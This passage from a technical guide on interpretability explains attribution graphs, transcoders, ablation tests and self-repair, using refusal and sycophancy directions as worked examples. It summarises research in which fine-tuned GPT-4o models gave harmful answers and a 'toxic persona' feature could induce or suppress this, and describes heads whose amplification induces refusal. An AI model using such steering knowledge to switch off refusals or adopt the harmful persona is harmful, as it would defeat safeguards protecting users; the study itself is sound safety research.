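The list also depends on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. A larger autoencoder might replace "weapon" with "explosive", "device" and "dangerous object", which is called feature splitting. If these contributed 1.3, 1.2 and 1.0 on the bomb prompt, they would still add up to 3.5, but none would rank above "asks for instructions". A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on certain words because a more specific feature includes its content. "Weapon" might be active for "rifle" but not for "bomb", so a researcher who followed only that feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the bomb as a weapon.

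Summing the contributions of related features before ranking them reduces both problems, and the total stays exact because the decomposition is a sum. Related features usually have similar decoder directions and activate on similar texts. Researchers should group features before looking at the scores, because afterwards it is easy to build a large group around a favoured explanation.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate two features that always appear together in the training data. A feature labelled "weapon" may therefore also represent requests for instructions. Testing the feature on texts that contain one concept without the other, such as a museum's description of a rifle, can show whether the label is right.

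### How few features are enough

A few features can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied versions of GPT-4o that gave harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. From an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning, then narrowed these to ten by steering with each one. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, activates on speech by morally questionable characters, and several of the others activate on sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model give harmful answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

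These ten features were the strongest candidates, but they do not fully explain the behaviour. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal actions but did not make it give more factually wrong answers, whereas a sarcasm feature did. No single feature reproduced the mixture of harmful behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models. The ten decoder directions were also more similar to each other than random directions are, though not equivalent, so they represent fewer than ten independent concepts.

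For refusal, Yeo and colleagues kept 20 features after attribution patching. When they repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request, seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were selected for every category. Changing these shared features affected refusal more than changing the features specific to a category.

Kazei's results show that a feature can control behaviour while explaining little of the direction. The one feature near the top of all three rankings promotes the word "as", which usually begins the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). Adding the feature's decoder direction made the model start that way on all 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly, and this took about half the strength needed with the probe's direction. But only about a third of the replies went on to refuse. The feature's cosine with the probe directions was between 0.16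 and 0.25, so it accounts for at most about 6% of their squared length.

Several other features were also more active on refusals. One feature, for apologies, was active on 97% of them, but adding its direction never made the model begin with an apology. The autoencoder explained only half of the variance in these activations, so its list of features may be incomplete. A few features can therefore be enough to steer the model while most of the direction, and possibly most of the projection, remains unexplained.

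### Tracing a feature back to components

A feature's contribution doesn't show which component wrote it. To find out, we can use the encoder direction $w_i$ as the new target, because $w_i$ determines how active the feature is, while the decoder direction $d_i$ is only what the decoder adds back. In most autoencoders, an active feature has $f_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, so its activation splits into direct writes just as a projection does.

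Suppose the "weapon" activation of 7.0 consists of 5.0 from head A, 2.0 from MLP M, 0.5 each from the embedding and head B, and −1.0 from the encoder's bias. Multiplying by $v \cdot d_i = 0.5$ gives each component's contribution to the projection through this feature. Head A contributes 2.5 of the feature's total of 3.5. Head A writes 3.0 directly to $v$, so the other 0.5 comes through other features or the error.

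Applying the same step to features from an earlier layer continues the trace from that layer. Repeating this for many features at once, with a method for tracing through the MLP layers, produces an attribution graph.

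## Building an attribution graph from a concept direction

An attribution graph traces all the features active on a prompt at once. Its nodes are features and tokens, and the weight of each edge is the direct contribution of one node to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graph with the next token's logit as the target. The projection onto a concept direction can replace the logit, because both are dot products of the residual stream with a fixed vector.

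### Making the computation linear on one prompt

The exact trace through attention heads stops at MLP layers. A transcoder lets it continue by approximating the MLP layer's output as a sum of fixed decoder directions:

$$m_\ell \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

The transcoder computes the activations $f_i$ from the layer's input, and only a few are above zero. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature writes only to its own layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature still reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for that layer and each later one.

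Ameisen and colleagues call a model with transcoder features in place of its MLP layers a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model and a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. (They left out tokens that the original predicted with over 80% confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text.)

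That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular prompt. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, which adds the transcoder's error back to every MLP output as a separate node and fixes the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the run on that prompt. The error nodes make all activations match the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the original model computes its activations in the same way.

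### The weight of one edge

Suppose a "weapon" feature in an early per-layer transcoder has activation 5.0 at the token "bomb", and $d$ is its decoder direction. The target is $v \cdot x$ at the last token. The feature adds $5.0\,d$ to the residual stream at "bomb", and only attention heads can carry this to the last token. Head A gives "bomb" an attention weight of 0.6, so it contributes

$$0.6 \times 5.0 \times v \cdot (W_A V_A d)$$

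to the projection, with the fixed normalisation scale folded into $V_A$. If the dot product is 0.6, this comes to 1.8. Suppose head B gives "bomb" a weight of 0.2 and has a dot product of −0.3. It then contributes −0.3. If no other head carries the feature's output, the edge from "weapon" to the target has a weight of 1.5.

In general, a contribution can pass through several heads in a row. Let $J$ be the matrix that maps a change in the residual stream at the feature's layer and position to the resulting change at the target, with attention and normalisation fixed and MLP outputs blocked. For a feature $s$, the edge weight is

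$$A_{s \to v} = f_s \; v^\top J\, d_s$$

For an edge that ends at another feature $t$, the encoder direction $w_t$ replaces $v$. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same factors for per-layer transcoders: a decoder direction, a Jacobian with the nonlinearities frozen, and an encoder direction. Because $J$ blocks MLP outputs, a path from "weapon" through MLP M appears as two edges, one from "weapon" to a feature of M and one from that feature to the target, and is not included in the 1.5.

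A single backward pass from the target computes $J^\top v$ for every earlier layer and position, and so gives all the edges into the target. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that following paths this way amounts to multiplying inputs by gradients.

With a cross-layer transcoder, one sums over the layers to which the feature writes. If $x$ is the residual stream entering layer $L$, only writes before $L$ count:

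$$A_{s \to v} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le m < L} v^\top J_m\, d_s^{\to m}$$

Here $\ell_s$ is the feature's own layer, $d_s^{\to m}$ is its decoder direction for layer $m$, and $J_m$ starts from the output of layer $m$. To compare the graph with a table of direct writes, one should group these terms by $m$, the layer whose output contains them. Grouping them by $\ell_s$ would attribute content to an early layer even though the model's own MLP layers write it much later.

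The edges into the target add up to the projection, apart from constant biases, so their sum can be checked as with direct writes. Like raw direct writes, the edges are measured from a zero baseline, so attributing the difference between the bomb and shed prompts to individual features requires building a second graph and subtracting feature by feature.

### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token, and even short prompts can give graphs with millions of edges. Their pruning method estimates how much each node influences the target along all paths. It takes the absolute value of every edge weight and divides by the total coming into the receiving node. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

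$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose a target receives 3.6 from a "harmful request" feature, 1.5 from a "weapon" feature and 0.9 from an error node. Their shares of the input are 60%, 25% and 15%. If "weapon" also supplies 75% of the input to "harmful request", its total influence on the target is 70%, with 25% direct and 60% × 75% = 45% through "harmful request".

One then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, called the threshold. With the default settings, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain 20% less of the behaviour than the full graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes and one of 0.8 left 55.

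Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead of taking their absolute values, but this could remove features that write strongly against the direction.

### Directions in circuit-tracer, and the cost

The open-source library circuit-tracer implements this construction. By default, it traces back from up to ten of the most likely next tokens (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). It also accepts arbitrary functions of the logits, such as the difference between two. A projection at an intermediate layer is not a function of the logits, but the PyPI page for a fork, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a demonstration of custom targets that can be "specific logits or directions".

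Anyone who uses such an option should check at which layer the code applies the vector. If the code puts $v$ where a token's output vector normally goes, the graph attributes the projection at the end of the model instead of the one at layer $L$. Features from layer $L$ or later would then appear in the graph, and the incoming edges would not add up to the projection at $L$.

Computing the edges into the target takes one backward pass, but a full graph needs another pass for each feature whose inputs are traced. A 20-token prompt with 100 active features per token needs about 2,000 passes. The fork runs these in batches of 256 and stops at 7,500 features by default, so it runs at most 30 batches. It therefore makes sense to compute the direct edges first and trace back only from the features with the largest edges.

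Transcoders often take up much more memory than the model itself. Circuit-tracer keeps their decoders on disk and loads them when needed, and Hanna and colleagues report that it handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. Training the transcoders, especially cross-layer ones, is a bigger obstacle than memory, so in practice most researchers can study only models with released transcoders.

### Concept-targeted attribution

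Palit and colleagues use a probe's score as the attribution target, a method they call concept-targeted attribution. They applied it to four concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using ready-made cross-layer transcoders. For toxicity, they compared rude sentences with polite paraphrases; for sentiment, positive film reviews with negative ones; for reasoning, questions that need several steps with simple trivia; and for truthfulness, true statements about cities, translations and other facts with false ones. They computed each direction as a difference of means at the last token. Each class had 5,000 examples, a fifth of which they set aside for validation.

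They pruned each graph to the features with 80% of the influence, then compared it with a graph for the next-token logit on the same prompt. The table shows the mean score after they removed each group of features, with the share of prompts whose top predicted token changed in brackets:

| Model and concept | Layer | Clean score | Probe-only removed | Logit-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
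| Gemma, toxicity | 22 | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 21 | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | 15 | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 14 | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Llama, toxicity | 14 | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | 15 | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
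| Llama, reasoning | 9 | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate sets of features represent a concept and choose the next token. In Gemma, the sentiment results support this as strongly as the toxicity results do, but the evidence from truthfulness is weaker. Gemma's truthfulness score depends mostly on the shared features, and removing them lowers it by 93%. In Llama, the truthfulness probe is right only 55% of the time, and the graph contains only about 11 probe-only features.

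Two rows have unexpected signs. Gemma's reasoning score is negative on the test prompts, so that graph explains why the probe gives a low reading. In Llama, the sentiment prompts are all negative, and removing the probe-only features moves the score from −0.47 to 2.40. This makes the magnitude about five times as large, although the paper describes it as a correct reduction in magnitude.

### How much of the separation follows from the method

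A feature that writes only after the probed layer can affect the next token but not the score, so its position alone can make it "logit-only". Palit and colleagues don't report how many logit-only features lie after the probed layer. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so four layers come after a probe that reads the input to layer 22, and twelve come after one at layer 14. In Llama, fifteen of the sixteen layers come after the truthfulness probe at layer 1, so most of that probe's roughly 359 logit-only features probably could not affect the score.

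In Gemma, at least some of the logit-only features must come before the probed layer, because removing them changed the toxicity score by 0.7. But the token changes suggest that later features matter a lot. Removing the shared features, which have to come before the probe, changed the token on only 38% of toxicity prompts, while removing the logit-only features always changed it. Ameisen and colleagues found that features which promote particular output tokens are common in late layers. Repeating the test with only the logit-only features before the probed layer would show how much the later ones matter.

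The opposite result also follows partly from how the features were selected. Probe-only features are missing from the pruned logit graph, usually because their estimated influence on the logit was small. If those estimates are reasonably accurate, removing the features should not change the top token. The test is also coarse, because a token's probability can fall a long way before another token becomes more likely.

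The paper has no control that removes an equal number of randomly chosen active features. The number of prompts is also unclear. The paper gives 50 per concept, but 17%, 25% and 67% of 50 are not whole numbers, so at least those rates must come from a different number of prompts.

The description of the directions is inconsistent too. According to the main text, Palit and colleagues made the four concept directions orthogonal by removing from each one its overlap with the previous ones, but according to the appendix, they used the unmodified differences of means for attribution. This matters because orthogonalising a truthfulness direction against toxicity, for example, takes credit away from any feature that writes the part they share. The paper also treats the directions' near-orthogonality as a property of the model, but orthogonalising them would make them nearly orthogonal in any model.

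None of this undermines the finding that removing about 190 probe-only features lowers the toxicity score by 60%. The evidence that the graph identifies features that affect the score is much stronger than the evidence for two separate mechanisms.

### The features behind the scores

To see which features distinguish high scores from low ones, Palit and colleagues predicted each prompt's score from the presence of 100 strongly active features. For toxicity, the predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of 0.86. The prediction relied mostly on two first-layer features, one active on insults about people's intelligence and the other on expletives and slurs. Each appears in about half of the prompts, and its presence shifts the predicted score by more than 17 points.

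The toxicity score therefore depends largely on particular words. The researchers chose paired sentences so that the probe could not rely on topic, but a polite paraphrase generally removes the rude words, so the probe can detect those instead. Cross-layer transcoders may also make the first layer look more important than it is. In Ameisen and colleagues' capital-cities example, a per-layer transcoder showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers, while the cross-layer version replaced them all with first-layer features. If later MLP layers repeatedly strengthen a signal for rude words, a cross-layer graph could hide this in the same way. A graph built with per-layer transcoders would show whether the later layers do this.

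The results for the other concepts are weaker:

- For sentiment, the most informative feature was active in 87 of 100 prompts, about equally on positive and negative reviews. It is the same feature that seemed to detect slurs in the toxicity graphs, but here the paper interprets it as a sign of film-review language. Subtracting a matched negative prompt would remove most of its contribution.
- For reasoning, one feature appeared in 71 graphs and in none for the trivia questions. It is active on choices between two options, such as "formal or casual", so it may reflect how the questions in one dataset are worded.
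- For truthfulness, a feature for place names helped to identify false statements. Many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country, so this too may be specific to the dataset.

Palit and colleagues also found that the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, which they take as evidence of a stable core across prompts. But a feature has to appear fairly often to be useful for prediction, and most features in a large transcoder are inactive on any given prompt. A fairer comparison would use other features active on the same kind of text.

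### Graph shape and probe accuracy

The paper's other main claim is that the shape of a graph predicts how good the probe is. Palit and colleagues built graphs for 100 prompts at every layer and computed 35 statistics for each graph, such as the number of nodes and the largest edge weight. They averaged each statistic over the prompts for each concept and layer, then used a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the probe's validation accuracy from the averages. In Gemma, the predictions had a rank correlation of $\rho = 0.91$ with the true accuracies and explained 84% of their variance. More accurate probes tended to have denser graphs, with stronger features and with influence concentrated in fewer nodes.

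A baseline that used only the average accuracy at each layer reached just $\rho = 0.08$, mostly because it ignored differences between concepts. Depth was more predictive once the researchers subtracted each concept's mean accuracy, which raised the baseline to 0.59 and the graph-based model to 0.93.

The cross-validation is also lenient. It kept each combination of concept and layer together, but the training data could include the layers just before and after the one under test. From the middle of the language model onwards, graphs at neighbouring layers shared about 90% of their features, and accuracy may also change little from one layer to the next. The fitted model could therefore do well by interpolating between layers. Holding out a whole concept is a better test. In Gemma, the correlations under this test were still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning, but in Llama they ranged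 from −0.74 to 0.48.

The vectors also differ, since the graphs explain the difference of means and the accuracies are for a covariance-corrected version of it. The paper suggests using graph shape to judge a representation without labels, but computing the direction and training the predictor both already required labels. Measuring accuracy on held-out examples is simpler and more reliable.

Building the graphs took little compute. All the Gemma experiments, including roughly 10,400 graphs, took about 37 hours on a single A100 GPU, so each graph took at most 13 seconds on average.

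### What limits every such graph

An error node has no inputs, so the trace stops there. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, the normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%. When the model refused a malware request whose words had scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at those words were error nodes. The graph showed refusal features at the start of the reply but not where they came from. Unusual prompts like this one are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

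The replacement score, one measure of the problem, is the share of the target's total influence that starts at tokens instead of errors. On one prompt, it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones. If a concept graph has a low score, its list of features covers only a small part of the computation.

A graph built with fixed attention weights can leave out the main step. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature at the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option. Separate methods can explain the attention scores. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced an attention feature for the graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

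The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. The graph then omits these features, even though their absence may be why the model answers. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" reveals them. Matched negative prompts can similarly reveal suppressed features relevant to a concept direction.

Each graph covers one prompt, and a different prompt can give a different graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Narrow features explain only part of this variation, because *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which traces attention rather than transcoder features, also found no single circuit for the Mary-and-John task, although the circuits for individual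 prompts fell into a few groups. For a concept direction, it is therefore better to build graphs for many prompts and report how often each group of related features appears.

Finally, the replacement model may respond to changes differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Testing in the original model therefore matters more for an edge from a first-layer feature to a direction at layer 22 than for an edge that spans only a few layers.

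## Testing whether the attributed components are necessary and sufficient

A ranking of components is a hypothesis about which ones produce the projection. Keeping only the selected components at their clean values tests whether they are sufficient, and removing only those components tests whether they are necessary.

### The two scores

Let $m$ be the measured quantity, such as the projection, and $C$ the selected set. The faithfulness score $F$ and the necessity score $N$ are

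$$F(C) = \frac{m(C \text{ alone}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}, \qquad N(C) = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(C \text{ removed})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report both scores for sets of connections and call a set faithful when $F$ reaches 85%. They do not cap scores above 100%, which mean that the run overshot its target.

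In the four-component example, the projection is 8.5 in the clean run and 4.0 in the corrupted run. Let the set contain only head A, and suppose for now that no component responds to any other. Putting A's clean output into the corrupted run raises the projection to 6.5, and putting its corrupted output into the clean run lowers it to 6.0:

$$F = \frac{6.5 - 4.0}{4.5} = 56\%, \qquad N = \frac{8.5 - 6.0}{4.5} = 56\%$$

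When the components' writes simply add, the necessity and sufficiency scores for any set both equal the set's share of the difference in direct writes, so we learn nothing new from the experiments.

Now suppose MLP M compensates for A's absence by writing 5.5 instead of 4.0. Removing A then lowers the projection only to 7.5, so $N$ falls to 22%. $F$ is still 56% because we hold M at its corrupted output when we test A alone. A gap between $F$ and $N$ therefore indicates that components interact. $F$ is denoising applied to a whole set and $N$ is noising, so a higher $F$ again suggests that components substitute for one another, and a higher $N$ suggests that they act jointly, as with the sycophancy connections that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu removed.

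Removing a set is the same as running its complement (all the other components) alone, so

$$N(C) = 1 - F(\text{complement of } C)$$

In the example, the complement recovers 78% of the gap without A, and A recovers 56%, for a sum of 134%. A sum above 100% means that the two sets can partly replace each other, while a sum below 100% means that each depends on the other.

### Connected and unconnected sets

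$F$ also depends on whether the selected components keep their recorded clean outputs or recompute their outputs. When A and M are selected and both keep their recorded outputs, the projection is 7.0 and $F$ is 67%. If M instead recomputes its output from A's clean output and the corrupted outputs of the embedding and head B, it writes 3.6, as in the earlier denoising example, so the projection is 6.6 and $F$ is 58%.

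If the test uses recorded outputs, $F$ for a projection is only a sum of direct writes. Denoising favours late components, so a researcher could get a high score by choosing the last few components that write to the projection. Recomputing the outputs is a stricter test, but the set must then include complete paths from the prompt to the projection.

A set of connections with such paths is called connected. The highest-scoring connections usually don't form a connected set, because they may all be next to the target. Both kinds of set are worth testing, since a top-ranked set can identify the main writers and a connected set can show how the projection arises from the prompt.

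### Controls

1. **Held-out prompts.** Split the prompts before doing anything else. For each trait, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used 256 questions to compute the direction, 64 to choose the layer and strength, 64 to score connections, 64 to choose the size of the set and 300 for final tests. They took the 64 questions for testing circuits from those 300. Prompts that share a question belong in the same split.
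2. **Matched random sets.** Draw several random sets with the same number of components, of the same types and from similar layers. For a connected set, the random sets should be connected too. If removing them lowers the projection nearly as much, the result says little about the selected components. A stricter version also matches the length of the outputs, because removing a long vector disturbs the residual stream more.
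3. **The complement.** Run everything outside the set alone and list its direct writes. These show which components replace the missing contribution.
4. **Two endpoints.** Measure the projection and the model's behaviour in the same runs.

If the projection falls but the behaviour doesn't change, the behaviour may depend on other content, or layers after the target may compensate. If the behaviour changes but the projection doesn't, either the set affects the behaviour through something other than the direction, or removing it has damaged the model more generally. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu scored the coherence of replies separately from their sycophancy, which helps detect such damage.

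Confidence intervals should resample questions rather than replies. Ten replies to each of 64 questions give 640 replies but only 64 independent cases.

### Restoring only the projection

Even if both endpoints change, the selected components may affect the behaviour through something else they write. A restoration test checks this. One removes the set and then, at the target layer, puts back only the projection, using the earlier edit for replacing a projection with its value from another run (here the clean one). The later layers then run as usual. The edit fixes the projection, so only the behaviour is informative. If $b$ measures it, the recovered share of the loss is

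$$R = \frac{b(\text{restored}) - b(\text{removed})}{b(\text{clean}) - b(\text{removed})}$$

Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 after removing the set and 2.0 after restoring the projection. Then $R$ is 80%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu recovered 94% in their refusal experiment.

A high $R$ means that the set affects this behaviour mostly through the projection. The behaviour may still depend on other content, which the components outside the set continue to write. If $R$ is low, the set may write other content that matters for the behaviour, the direction may be a poor estimate, or the removal may have disturbed the residual stream so much that later layers respond abnormally.

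Two further runs help to interpret the result. The first restores the entire residual stream at every position. This must bring back the clean behaviour exactly, because the later layers then receive their original input. If it doesn't, the code has an error. The second run reverses the test by restoring everything except the projection. If this also brings back the behaviour, the model can produce it without the projection.

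The test is easiest to run at the end of the prompt. In free generation, the clean and edited replies soon contain different words, and after that there are no matching clean activations to restore.

### Heads that can induce refusal but are not needed for it

*Refusal mechanisms*, an early study of Llama-2-7b-chat by Arditi and Obeso, found six attention heads that could induce refusal. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs on harmless requests with their outputs from a harmful prompt, the model responded more cautiously. When asked how to make a pie, it warned about illegal ingredients but still offered to help. It refused outright when the researchers doubled the substituted outputs.

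However, the model still refused harmful prompts when the researchers ablated the six heads or replaced their outputs with those from a harmless prompt. The heads are therefore sufficient for refusal, at least when amplified, but not necessary.

Other components might write towards refusal in every run on a harmful prompt, or only when the six heads are missing. Comparing their direct writes with and without the heads would show which. Their writes would already be large in the clean run if they write in parallel with the heads, and would grow after the removal if they act as backups.

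### How large self-repair is

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation, called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's attention or MLP output with outputs from other prompts and measured how the later layers' direct effects on the top token's logit changed. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

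Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer, which increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally write against the top token and did so less when the earlier attention layer's contribution was removed. The MLP layers' share of the compensation grew with depth. The lost direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Past layer 13, the average compensation was always smaller than the loss.

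These two mechanisms differ in whether the removed component contributes to the final projection in the clean run. If it writes 2.0 and a later component always cancels this with −2.0, the removed component's net contribution is zero. But it supplies the full 2.0 if a backup writes that amount only when the component is missing. $N$ is zero in both cases, so a low $N$ alone is no reason to drop a component from an attribution.

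Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the total change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same formula works for a projection. In the example where M compensates for A, self-repair is −1.0 − (−2.5) = 1.5.

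Self-repair was common in the later layers of several model families, but it varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. An average $N$ of 50% might therefore combine prompts where removal has its full effect with prompts where it has none. Plotting the drop against the direct write for each prompt would show whether it does.

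Part of the compensation involves no backup component and comes from the final normalisation, which inflates the logits when a removal shrinks the residual stream, as Oskin also pointed out. If the normalisation scale changes from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta d$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale thus offsets more than half of the loss.

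Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme percentages. Normalisation can also affect a projection on the raw residual stream, because the components before the target layer read normalised inputs, and removing a component can enlarge those inputs. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale fell on 91% of the tested tokens when the head's output was resampled and on all of them when it was set to zero. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either not setting outputs to zero or freezing the normalisation scale.

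Much of the MLP compensation came from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But these neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Adding one fixed group of backup neurons to the selected set would therefore miss much of the compensation.

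Self-repair may happen because several layers can do the same job, and each does whatever earlier layers have left undone. Rushing and Nanda tested this on the backup heads in the Mary-and-John task. These heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But heads that do basic jobs, such as marking each token with the one before it, don't seem to have backups, so this explanation is incomplete.

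Compensation can also be a by-product of corrections that occur in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and the pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Scaling up a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the output often made the next layer write in the missing output's direction.

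Suppose a layer writes 2.0 along $v$ and the next layer responds with −0.8. Removing the first write also removes the response, so the projection falls by only 1.2. If $J$ contains the partial derivatives of the next layer's output with respect to its input, $v \cdot Jv$ estimates the response to a write of 1 along $v$, which here is −0.4. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer almost fully reverses writes along some directions and reinforces writes along others, so one has to measure the response for the concept direction itself. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so its self-repair must have other causes.

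Removing components together can reveal compensation that is not visible when they are removed one at a time. In the four-component example, removing A alone gives an $N$ of 22%, and removing M alone gives 11%. Replacing both with their corrupted outputs lowers the projection to 5.5, which gives an $N$ of 67%, because M can no longer compensate for A.

### When a patch along a direction creates its own effect

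Self-repair can make an important component look unnecessary. Patching along a direction can cause the opposite error, making an activation look as if it normally carries a concept when it doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the hidden vector $h = (x, 0, x)$ and then computes $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, so the output equals the input. The entry $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call such a direction disconnected. The entry $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the signal. Now run the network with $x = 1$ and patch in the projection from a run with $x = 5$:

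| Direction of the patch | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching $h_3$, although it combines two directions and patching either one alone has no effect. The projections in the two runs differ because of $h_1$. The patch spreads this difference over $h_1$ and $h_2$, which sets $h_2$ to 2, a value it never takes in an ordinary run.

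The hidden activations of an MLP layer are especially prone to this. In GPT-2 small, they have 3,072 entries, but the layer's output has only 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in one such layer that encodes which name comes first in the Mary-and-John task. They trained the direction so that patching along it would change the model's answer. The patch removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names, but only 13.5% after they deleted the disconnected part of the direction. Replacing all the layer's hidden activations slightly increased the difference.

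Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how the network represents information. They argue that the test would also reject $h_3$, the direction that really carries the signal in the toy network. Part of $h_3$ is disconnected too, because changes in $h_2$ and $h_3$ can cancel in the output. They calculate that patching along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

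This figure depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as a patch along a direction requires, the hidden vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. But the illusory direction then passes the test as well, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than $h_3$ does. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in the toy network, but wrong that rescaling makes it stricter on $h_3$.

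They also dispute the evidence from real models. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A change in logits can look large without affecting behaviour. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the logits halfway can matter.

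Another objection concerns factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction may simply insert the answer it was trained to produce. They recommend training each direction on many examples and testing it on different ones. This objection doesn't apply to the name-position experiment, which used held-out names and sentences.

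Both groups found a much better direction for name position in the residual stream after the same layer. When Wu and colleagues patched along it, the model gave the intended answer in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP direction. The residual stream is a safer place to patch because everything written earlier at that token position must pass through it. Makelov and colleagues also found that the direction's effect barely changed when they removed the part that the name movers cannot read, and that the heads known to send this information write along the direction.

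## Refusal and sycophancy directions traced to their writers

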